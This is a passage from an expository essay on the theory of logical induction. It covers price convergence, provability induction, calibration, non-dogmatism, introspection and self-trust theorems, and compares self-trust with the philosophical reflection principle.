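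There is a trade-off between the time a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to approach their final values. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how large it is. The note *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that part of the trade-off depends only on how the days are numbered. It takes a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth is day 2^(2ⁿ), and renumbers those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The renumbered market withstands even traders that take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps on day n.

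If an exponential-time trader could exploit the renumbered market, another trader could exploit the original market by copying its orders on the selected days and doing nothing on the others. Day n of the renumbered market is day 2^(2ⁿ) of the original, so any running time exponential in n is eventually less than a polynomial in the original day number. The copy would therefore be efficiently computable, and no efficiently computable trader can exploit the original market. The renumbered market has better prices by its fourth day only because computing them takes as much work as 65,536 ordinary days.

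Computability also limits what a faster algorithm could achieve. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies coherent probabilities for sentences of arithmetic, meaning probabilities that obey the laws of probability exactly. If every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The paper's most natural weaker system is based on provability instead of truth. A formula can define its probabilities, but no program can compute them. LIA avoids this obstacle because its prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day.

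Restricting what people may bet on can make pricing much easier. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) concerns a different kind of automated prediction market, in which people can bet on many combinations of outcomes. Pricing these bets is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. But the paper gives a fast pricing method for bets that a number will fall within a range. This result doesn't speed up LIA, whose traders may bet on any sentence, but it suggests that a useful approximation might have to limit the sentences it covers.

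The lack of a practical algorithm matters for proposed uses of the theory. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) considers an agent that must deal with an unfamiliar program and can't yet prove whether the program will cooperate. A logical inductor's price for "the other program will cooperate" would give the agent a degree of confidence in the meantime. But computing that price with LIA would usually take much longer than running the other program to see what it does.

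### Turning any logical inductor into a market

LIA is only one way to build a logical inductor, and someone might build another without simulating any traders. That inductor's prices could still be the prices of a market that contains every polynomial-time trader.

To see why, we can take the prices of any logical inductor and work out what all the polynomial-time traders, with budgets and weights as in LIA, would together order at those prices. If we then add one more trader that always places the opposite order, the orders cancel every day, so MarketMaker could accept the prices.

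This trick would work for any prices if the extra trader had unlimited money. But the extra trader loses whatever the others gain, so if they exploited the prices, its losses would eventually exceed any budget and it would have to stop. A logical inductor's prices limit each polynomial-time trader's gains, so the extra trader can keep going on a finite budget if the weights shrink fast enough. Otherwise, infinitely many limited gains can still add up to an unlimited total. There may be no way to compute weights that shrink fast enough.

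The result shows only that a logical inductor's prices are compatible with such a market. It doesn't show that the market would arrive at them by itself, because a trader that cancels everyone else's orders would also let the market settle at many other prices.

It also leaves much freedom in choosing the weights, budgets and extra trader. For example, someone could add a trader to LIA with a $1 million budget that bets that every digit of π is a 7. This could distort the prices for a very long time, until the trader lost its money. The market would still be a logical inductor, because the combined trader's largest possible loss would rise from $2 to $1,000,002, which an exploiting trader's unlimited gains would still eventually outweigh.

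## What happens to the prices as computation continues

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove many theorems about the prices' accuracy and consistency. Most of the proofs use the same method. They suppose that the prices lack some good property, and then describe a trader that would make unlimited money as a result. The traders below switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules don't allow, but continuous versions work too.

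### Every price settles

The price of any one sentence approaches a fixed value. In symbols, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists for every sentence φ. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell below 45 cents, sell it when the price next rose above 55 cents, and then wait for the next fall. It would gain at least 10 cents on each swing and never have more than 45 cents at risk. It wouldn't need to predict when the price would turn, only to react when it did.

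The limiting prices are also coherent. They meet three conditions:

- If the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices with these properties amount to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms.

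A trader that buys an underpriced theorem every day enforces the first condition, and one that sells an overpriced refutable sentence enforces the second. For the third, suppose the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" settle at 30, 40 and 80 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out both φ and ψ being true, a trader can sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 80 cents and buy one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents. If one of the two is true, the trader collects $1 and owes $1, and if neither is true, it collects and owes nothing. It keeps 10 cents either way and can repeat the trade every day.

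The limiting prices are the probabilities of a logically omniscient reasoner, the kind that classical probability theory assumes. No program can compute them all, so a logical inductor never has all of them on any given day.

Mercier and colleagues argue that probabilities of this kind, which a program can approach but not compute, are useless to finite beings. At any step, nobody knows whether the latest figure is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. The objection applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices, since no program can determine in general when a price will be close to its limit.

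A reasoner who simply waited for proofs would also price every theorem correctly in the limit, so any advantage of logical induction must come from its prices before the proofs arrive.

### The nth sentence by day n

Suppose a program prg takes a number n as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. They can prove each case, because the steps of running prg on a particular input amount to a proof. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, prg outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing φₙ down is quick even if running prg is very slow. Suppose prg is so slow that the deductive process doesn't release φₙ until day 10ⁿ.

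A reasoner who waited for proofs would know about φ₂₀ only on day 10²⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor does much better. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Provability induction means that, for any efficiently computable sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For example, if these prices are above 99 cents from day 500 onwards, φ₅₀₀ is priced above 99 cents on day 500, even if its proof arrives only on day 10⁵⁰⁰. Similarly, the prices approach $0 for an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences.

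If the theorem failed, the price of φₙ on day n would be below some fixed level, such as 99 cents, on infinitely many days. As with the list of simple sums, a trader could then buy one cheap sentence at a time, wait for its proof, and make at least a cent each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust a new one long before he could prove it.

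They say that a logical inductor assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to a sequence of sentences "in a timely manner" if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N

If a program can write out the sequence φₙ efficiently, it can also write out φ₂ₙ or the sequence whose nth member is sentence number n². The theorem applies to these sequences too, so a logical inductor eventually prices sentence n² well by day n, rather than only by day n². Good prices also last if the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern. For large n, the price of φₙ then stays close to the pattern on every day from day n onwards.

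But nothing in the definition limits the size of N. The trader just described shows how weak the pressure on the prices can be. If it buys φ₁ on day 1, it must wait until day 10. If it then buys φ₁₀, it must wait until day 10¹⁰, and its third wait lasts until day 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. By then it has made three purchases and may have gained three cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to keep the proofs simple and that a cleverer one would make money faster. Still, "timely" describes the order in which proofs and good prices eventually arrive, not how soon the good prices arrive.

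The prices of sentences the reasoner can't yet settle also come to reflect how those sentences are related. On each input, exactly one of "prg outputs 0", "prg outputs 1" and "prg outputs 2" is true. If their prices on day n added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, owe $1 in the end, and keep 10 cents. The total therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which output is correct. The same holds for any efficiently computable list of groups in which a fixed number of sentences is true. For example, if exactly three out of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3.

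### From an uninformed price to a settled one

These relationships don't determine how the $1 should be divided among the three outputs. Without a better guide, a good reasoner relies on how often sentences of each kind are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to do the same.

They call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of the sentences is true in the long run and the fraction is the same in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even a rule that uses the market's prices. All the sentences must be ones that the axioms can prove or refute. To allow partial selections, each sentence gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. The condition is

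(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

where tᵢ is 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. The theorem states that if an efficiently computable sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, then Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

Let φₙ be "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7", and suppose that these sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, which is plausible but unproved. If the market kept overpricing them, a trader could profit by selling one share at a time, as it could from the reasoner who always priced a 7 at 91 cents. An unlucky run of 7s might put the trader behind for a while, but the fraction of 7s among its sales must approach 1/10, so its net loss is bounded and its profit eventually grows without limit.

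The fiftieth sentence in this sequence is about digit number 10⁵⁰. If 50 days were enough for the market to learn the pattern, the sentence's price might change as follows.

| Stage | Information available | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No trader has traded the sentence | None | 0 in LIA |
| Traders begin to trade it | Too few results to show a pattern | Anything, say 50 cents |
| Day 50 | Results for earlier digits | About 10 cents |
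| The process has settled the digit | The digit itself | Approaches 0 or $1 |

LIA gives an initial price of 0 to every sentence it has not yet evaluated, so this price carries no information about π. The last stage may not begin until around day 10⁵⁰, because a proof that simply writes out the calculation would be enormously long.

The price falls from 50 cents to 10 cents because the reasoner learns a pattern from other digits. It moves for the last time when she computes the digit in question. Both changes make her more accurate on average. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the price in dollars and the truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. If one sentence in ten is true, the average squared error is 0.25 at a price of 50 cents and 0.09 at 10 cents. The error is zero once the price matches the settled answer.

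But learning the pattern doesn't improve the price of every sentence. If digit number 10⁵⁰ is a 7, the fall from 50 cents to 10 cents moves the price away from the truth and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81. This happens to about one sentence in ten. None of the theorems guarantees that the price of a given sentence improves every day, and no sensible reasoner could promise that, because she would have to know which digits were 7s to avoid lowering those prices.

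### Calibration and correlated sentences

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements she gives an 80% probability are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Suppose the axioms can prove or refute every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence, and we select the sentences whose price on their own day lies between a and b. If there are infinitely many selected sentences and the fraction of them that are true approaches a limit, the limit lies between a and b. Otherwise, a trader could profit much as the one that sold overpriced 7s did. If only 70% of the sentences priced around 80 cents were true, it could sell them one at a time.

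Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If every even-numbered sentence in a list is true and every odd-numbered one is false, a reasoner who prices them all at 50 cents is perfectly calibrated but has missed an obvious pattern. The paper also proves that the prices are unbiased. When any efficient rule selects sentences, the difference between their average price and the fraction that are true converges to zero if it converges at all. The 50-cent prices fail this test when the rule selects the even-numbered sentences, because all of those are true.

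The condition that the fraction approaches a limit is important because the truth of many sentences may depend on a single fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth cluster state that the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) is too large to write out in the observable universe. The deductive process won't settle whether such a digit is even until long after the whole cluster has passed.

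A reasoner who can't predict the digit should price every sentence in the cluster at 50 cents. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of the list so far. The ninth, for example, contains 100 million of the first 111,111,111 sentences. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences she has priced at 50 cents by the end of that cluster are true. If the tenth digit is then odd, the fraction falls to 10% or less by the end of the tenth cluster. Her record therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, even though every price was reasonable.

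The calibration theorem still applies, but if the fraction of true sentences never approaches a limit, it guarantees only that the fraction returns infinitely often to the range from a to b, or arbitrarily close to it. Counting the ninth cluster as 100 million separate forecasts is misleading anyway, because the cluster tests only one guess about one digit.

A stronger version of the theorem about pseudorandom sequences deals with this by limiting the total weight a selection may put on sentences that come between one sentence and the day when that sentence's answer becomes available. A huge cluster therefore can't count as a huge amount of evidence. If odd and even digits are unpredictable and equally common under these selections, the theorem shows that the prices in the clusters approach 50 cents.

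A trader faces the same restriction. If it bought a share of every sentence in each cluster, it would make larger and larger bets on single digits, and its possible losses would be unlimited.

### Sentences the axioms leave open

If the axioms don't prove a sentence φ, its limiting price P∞(φ) is less than 1, and if they don't refute φ, P∞(φ) is greater than 0. A sentence that they neither prove nor refute therefore has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. It applies only to the limit, since a logical inductor may assign unreasonably extreme prices on any finite number of days.

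Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms never refute approached 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit, which is enough to exploit the market.

The theory also sets a minimum that depends on how complicated the sentence is. If the axioms don't refute φ, then

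P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ))

where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, on a fixed computer that needs no separate signal for where a program ends, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Each extra bit halves the minimum.

A related theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner treated the usual axioms of set theory as independent and gave each a probability of 50%, the probability that the first n were all true would be 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor avoids this. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the reasoner already accepts, the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is.

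### Why examples don't lead to certainty

For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, so its price approaches $1. But the axioms don't prove that this holds for every input, so by non-dogmatism the limiting price of the general claim must be below $1, even though the deductive process eventually releases every case.

A trader can't exploit this gap. If it bought the general claim at 90 cents every day, its possible losses would have no limit, because the deductive process never rules out the truth assignments in which all the released cases are true and the general claim is false. Under those assignments, the trader would lose another 90 cents each day.

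Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as she sees all its cases. Many people would expect good inductive reasoning to meet this condition, but it conflicts with other reasonable requirements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a proof of the conflict after a July 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the proof's release.

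The result concerns two forms of sentence. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, because a program can check any one even number. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number x there is a number y such that x and y together pass a test of this kind. The twin prime conjecture has this form, because it states that for every number x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

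If computable prices have limits that obey the basic laws of probability, and every true Π₁ sentence has a limiting price of 1, then every false Π₂ sentence has a limiting price of 0. A false Π₂ sentence, which has the form "for every x, some y works", must fail for some value of x, say 17. Then "no y works for 17" is a true Π₁ sentence, so its limiting price is 1. It implies that the Π₂ sentence is false, so the limiting price of the Π₂ sentence is 0.

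At least one true Π₂ sentence must have a limiting price of 0. If every true Π₂ sentence had a limiting price above 0, a Π₂ sentence would be true exactly when there was some positive fraction and some day after which its price always stayed above that fraction. But logicians have proved that no condition of this form ("there is a fraction and a day such that, on every later day...") holds for exactly the true Π₂ sentences. A reasoner who learns to be certain of every true Π₁ sentence therefore becomes certain that some true Π₂ sentence is false.

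Mercier and colleagues consider a reasoner that applies Gaifman's idea to claims of every form. The probability it gives to "some number has this property" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. Working up from simple claims to more complicated ones, they prove that the reasoner must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can approach them.

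Garrabrant and colleagues keep computable prices, a coherent limit and non-dogmatism, and give up certainty about general claims. This seems the better choice, because a reasoner who stops slightly short of certainty about prg makes a smaller mistake than one who is certain of something false. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the shortfall will be small. The limiting price of the general claim might be 99.9 cents or much lower.

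### The limiting prices fail the test

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, written under the pseudonym Diffractor, shows that if someone could look up the limiting prices and use them every day from the start, an efficiently computable trader would exploit her. This is a problem for treating the limiting prices as the ideal for a logical inductor.

The argument uses sentences about an endless string of 0s and 1s whose digits the axioms leave completely open. The first digit has two possibilities, the first two digits have four, and the first ten have 1,024. Exactly one of the 1,024 sentences describing the first ten digits is true, so coherent prices for them add up to $1, and at least one sentence costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. A trader who spends $1 on that sentence gets at least 1,024 shares.

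Each day, the trader sells the shares it has and spends $1 on the next sentence in the list. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and is never down by more than $1. But as it moves to longer strings, it sometimes holds thousands and later millions of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible truth assignment. Its possible profit has no limit, so it exploits the market.

A real logical inductor can resist this trader because its prices keep moving. If the price falls by a twentieth of a cent while the trader holds 1,024 shares, the trader loses about 51 cents when it sells them.

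Diffractor concluded that the criterion is probably too strict and suggested two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore profits that occur only in a set of truth assignments with total probability zero. The truth assignment that makes this trader rich is so irregular that no program could list its digits, so it may be unreasonable to expect protection against a bet on it. The other is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if its possible profit tends to infinity. Diffractor's trader would not count, because it is usually down $1 and only occasionally has a large possible profit.

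A comment on the post argues that the second change wouldn't help. A trader could look for a series of claims, each adding a condition to the one before, with the nth priced at no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. By spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth claim, it would get at least one share of each for at most $1 in total. If all the claims were true, its profit would keep growing and never fall back. The comment only sketches the proof, and making the trader's strategy continuous would take more work.

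In a later discussion of the theory, a commenter replying to Diffractor called the result puzzling but "far from damning". The commenter mentioned an unpublished weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. Someone could choose prices that meet it for one particular deductive process, but they would have to know in advance what that process would prove. The commenter also stated a theorem, from memory and without a proof, that any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original. On this view, the original criterion is stricter than necessary for a single process, but the extra strictness excludes no general method of reasoning.

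## What a logical inductor expects of its own later prices

Nobody can look up a logical inductor's limiting prices, so a reasoner who computes for longer can reach only her prices on some later day. A program computes those prices, and arithmetic can describe programs, so the sentences a logical inductor has to price include some about its own prices, such as "on day 1,000, the price of Goldbach's conjecture is above 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to price claims about the current day's prices accurately, and that its current prices come to match its expectations of later ones.

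### Sentences about the current day's prices

Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let ψₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents". By the introspection theorem, the price of ψₙ on day n is, in the long run, close to $1 when the price of φₙ is inside that range and close to $0 when it is outside. This may not hold when the price of φₙ is very close to 60 or 70 cents.

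In general, the bounds aₙ and bₙ can change from day to day. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

A trader can enforce this because its strategy may depend on the day's prices. If φₙ costs 65 cents and ψₙ costs less than 99 cents, the trader buys a share of ψₙ. The deductive process eventually releases the calculation of the price, which proves ψₙ, and the trader makes at least a cent. The margins are necessary because the trader's order must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't buy a whole share when φₙ costs 69.99 cents and none when φₙ costs 70.

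The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since people may have knowledge they are not aware of. Their own theorem is more limited and doesn't guarantee that the reasoner is right about her own price for any particular sentence on any particular day.

The exception near the bounds allows for sentences about their own prices, like χ. Let χₙ be a version that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 80 cents, a result they call paradox resistance. If the price were clearly below or clearly above 80 cents on infinitely many days, a continuous trader could profit by buying or selling, respectively, on those days.

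"Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to someone whose friend has a scanner that reads beliefs. The friend asks how likely she thinks it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that the claim is true, that makes it false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, that makes it true. Her probability ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell which side the scanner will find. Similarly, χₙ is the claim that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, and that price may be a minute fraction of a cent above or below 80 cents. Once someone has computed the day-n price precisely enough to tell which, the price of χₙ can move to $0 or $1.

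### Expected values of numbers not yet worked out

A later price is a number, so the theory needs expected values as well as prices for sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that, according to the axioms, describes exactly one number. One example is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise". Another is the output of a long computation, such as a logical inductor's price for a sentence on a later day. For simplicity, Garrabrant and colleagues consider only variables with values between 0 and 1.

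The expectation of such a variable X on day n is an average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are $1, 80 cents, 40 cents and 20 cents. The expectation of X is the average of these prices in dollars, 0.6. The thresholds get closer together each day.

An average of prices between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. The more familiar method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results could give a total above 1, because a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might give high prices to several values at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expectations approach fixed values and behave like ordinary averages in the long run. If a variable is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, its expectation on day n comes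 to match the price of φₙ.

So when the theory refers to what a logical inductor "expects", it means a number calculated from the day's prices.

### No expected change

When the reasoner prices a sentence on day n, a deferral function f gives the day f(n) on which to check the price again. With f(n) = n + 7, she looks seven days ahead, while with f(n) = 10ⁿ she looks from day 20 to day 10²⁰. Day f(n) must always come after day n. A program must also be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that an efficiently computable trader can recognise the day when it arrives.

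Let qₙ be the price that φₙ will have on day f(n). On day n, this is a logically uncertain variable. For any deferral function and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

In the long run, a logical inductor's price for a sentence today equals the average price it expects to assign later. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem "no expected net update". The inductor can't keep pricing sentences at 30 cents while expecting to price them at 50 cents tomorrow. If it expects 50 cents, it should move to 50 cents now.

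A trader could profit from the gap. It would buy a share of φₙ for 30 cents and sell a bundle of shares for 50 cents that pays roughly the price of φₙ on day f(n). On that day, it would sell its share of φₙ at the market price and use the money to cover what it owed on the bundle. It would keep about 20 cents whether the price had gone up or down.

The same result holds for expectations. If Xₙ is an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables and Yₙ is the expectation of Xₙ on day f(n), then Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Yₙ) approaches zero.

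A reasoner whose expected price change is zero can still expect thinking to change her price, but she can't predict the direction of the change on average. Suppose she prices "the 10⁵⁰th digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, and that a calculation could show whether the digit is odd before it found the digit itself.

| What she has worked out by the later day | Possible later prices | Average later price | Average size of the change |
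|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 cents for certain | 10 cents | 0 |
| Whether the digit is odd | 20 cents or 0, each with probability 0.5 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| The digit itself | Near $1 with probability 0.1, near 0 with probability 0.9 | 10 cents | 18 cents |

In the last row, the price has a one-in-ten chance of rising 90 cents and a nine-in-ten chance of falling 10 cents, so the expected change is zero even though the price is certain to move by at least 10 cents.

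### Why an average is not enough for trust

A reasoner can satisfy this condition even if she has no reason to trust her later prices. Suppose she prices a sentence at 50 cents and plans to toss a coin tomorrow, raising the price to 90 cents on heads and lowering it to 10 cents on tails. Her expected later price is still 50 cents. But the coin has nothing to do with the sentence, so heads would give her no reason to pay 90 cents for a share.

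A stronger theorem rules this out by letting the reasoner give more weight to some later prices than to others. Let wₙ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n). Then

Eₙ(Xₙ · wₙ) − Eₙ(Yₙ · wₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

The coin-tosser fails if the weight is 1 when the later price is 90 cents and 0 when it is 10 cents. The first expectation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the sentence is as likely to be true after heads as after tails. The second is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

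Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a bundle of goods of uncertain value. Suppose the weight selects the cases in which the reasoner will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents. The theorem then means, roughly, that her present estimate of the bundle's value in those cases equals her present estimate of what she will later think it is worth.

The self-trust theorem applies this to sentences. Let φₙ count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let wₙ now be a soft threshold, the kind of gradual condition that traders use, which rises from 0 to 1 as the later price qₙ goes from p to p + δₙ. Up to an error that shrinks to zero,

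Eₙ(φₙ · wₙ) ≥ p · Eₙ(wₙ)

This means that the reasoner's current probability for φₙ, given that her later probability will be above p, is at least about p. She may price the claim about the digit at 10 cents today, but given that her later price will be above 95 cents, she thinks the claim is at least about 95% likely. This reading requires Eₙ(wₙ) to stay bounded away from zero, since otherwise the permitted error could be larger than both sides of the inequality.

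The weighted theorem also shows how much accuracy the reasoner expects to gain. Write p for today's price of φ and q for the later price, and use q itself as the weight. The theorem then makes Eₙ(φ · q) approximately equal to Eₙ(q²). Since φ is 0 or 1, φ² = φ, so the expected squared error of the later price is

Eₙ((φ − q)²) = Eₙ(φ) − 2Eₙ(φ · q) + Eₙ(q²) ≈ p − Eₙ(q²)

The expected squared error of today's price is p − p². The expected improvement is therefore Eₙ(q²) − p², which is the variance of the later price q, so the reasoner expects a larger gain in accuracy when she expects her price to move more. For the claim about the digit, finding out whether the digit is odd reduces the expected error from 0.09 to 0.08, and finding the digit itself reduces it to zero.

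### When the later price is bound to be wrong

Self-trust would fail for some sentences if its threshold were sharp. Let φₙ be the sentence "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Paradox resistance implies that the later price of φₙ comes very close to 50 cents. The reasoner can see in advance that φₙ is false if its later price is 50 cents or more. Her price for "φₙ is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" therefore approaches 0.

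With a sharp threshold, self-trust would require this price to be at least half the inductor's price for "the later price is at least 50 cents". The inductor prices that sentence at about 50 cents, so the minimum would be about 25 cents. The inductor would then have to trust a later price that it can already prove wrong.

The soft threshold avoids the problem because it gives almost no weight to prices only slightly above 50 cents. The later price of φₙ gets so close to 50 cents that both sides of the inequality approach zero. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, a reasoner who supposes that the later price is exactly 50 cents should give φₙ a very low probability, but if she supposes only that it is extremely close to 50 cents, she should give φₙ about 50%. She can trust her later prices in general and still correctly expect them to be wrong about a paradox.

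### The reflection principle

Philosophers had discussed a similar kind of trust for decades. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen defended a principle called Reflection. In symbols,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's present probability and Cr₁ is her probability at some later time. If she supposes that she will later think A 90% likely, she should now think A 90% likely on that supposition. It follows that her present probability is the average of her possible later ones.

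Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the usual Dutch book for the reflection principle. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that she will later give A a probability of 90%, but thinks A only 60% likely in that case. A bookmaker buys a share of A from her for 60 cents, on the condition that the sale is void unless her probability becomes 90%. If it does, he sells the share back to her for 90 cents. He also bets her 15 cents, at her own even odds, that it won't, so he makes 15 cents whatever happens.

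Another argument is about accuracy rather than money. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) describes a person about to do an experiment that will leave her with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the result. If her present probability is 0.5, she could move to 0.3 and be closer to every probability she might end up with. With suitable measures of distance, this kind of reasoning requires her present probability to be the weighted average of the later ones.

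The principle has well-known counterexamples. Maher (1992) describes someone who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks she will think she can. Reflection requires her to believe now that she can drive safely after ten drinks. In another case that Briggs discusses, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will forget the meal and remember only that he has spaghetti for one dinner in ten. He should not lower his probability that he is eating spaghetti to 10% now, even though Reflection requires it.

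Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of the critics' examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. In response, van Fraassen offers a more general version of the Reflection principle that doesn't rely on Dutch books. Briggs instead restricts Reflection to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. She argues that for everyone else, the Dutch book reveals self-doubt, not inconsistency. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that agents who fall short of this ideal need not treat their future selves as authorities.

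A logical inductor can have a day of badly wrong prices. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, every price is 0 on day 23. Under strict reflection, an inductor that foresaw this on day 22 would have to price "1+1=2" at 0 that day too. The self-trust theorem doesn't require this, because it allows exceptions on any finite number of days. But if every price were 0 on infinitely many days, a trader could get a share of "1+1=2" for nothing on each of them and exploit the market. The criterion therefore rules out infinitely many such days, which partly explains why a logical inductor can trust its later prices in the long run.

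### Conditioning on evidence

For a Bayesian who expects to update on new evidence, the matching result is simple arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues use a murder investigation with Miss Scarlet as a suspect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the detective will find her fingerprints. If he finds them, he will think her 90% likely to be guilty, and if he doesn't, 20% likely. His present probability must be

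0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

This equation holds exactly for every claim on every day if the detective's probabilities are coherent and he updates by conditioning. The corresponding theorem for logical inductors holds only approximately and in the long run, because their prices on a given day don't have to be coherent.

For the digits of π, the Bayesian result is trivial, because a logically omniscient reasoner has nothing left to learn about them. Spohn (2023) applies the reflection principle only to claims about the world, and considers the epistemology of the formal sciences a different topic that his methods can't handle. Logical induction extends an approximate form of the principle to that topic.

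### What self-trust does not guarantee

Every expectation in these theorems is calculated from prices on day n. The theorems show that the reasoner now defers to her later prices, but not that those prices will be closer to the truth. The expected fall in squared error is also estimated from her present prices, so the estimate may be bad if those prices are bad.

The theorem on unbiased prices compares prices with the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it needs no convergence condition when the selected sentences are spaced far enough apart for a fast program to work out each answer before the next sentence comes up. This gives the reasoner's trust some basis in fact, but the theorem covers only averages and doesn't compare a sentence's price on one day with its price on another.

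Like the theorems about accuracy, the self-trust theorems put no bound on how long the errors take to become small, so they guarantee nothing about a single sentence between two given days. Anyone arguing that an agent would gain by waiting from one day to another must therefore add some assumption about those two days.

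## The case that an agent with these beliefs would pay to think longer

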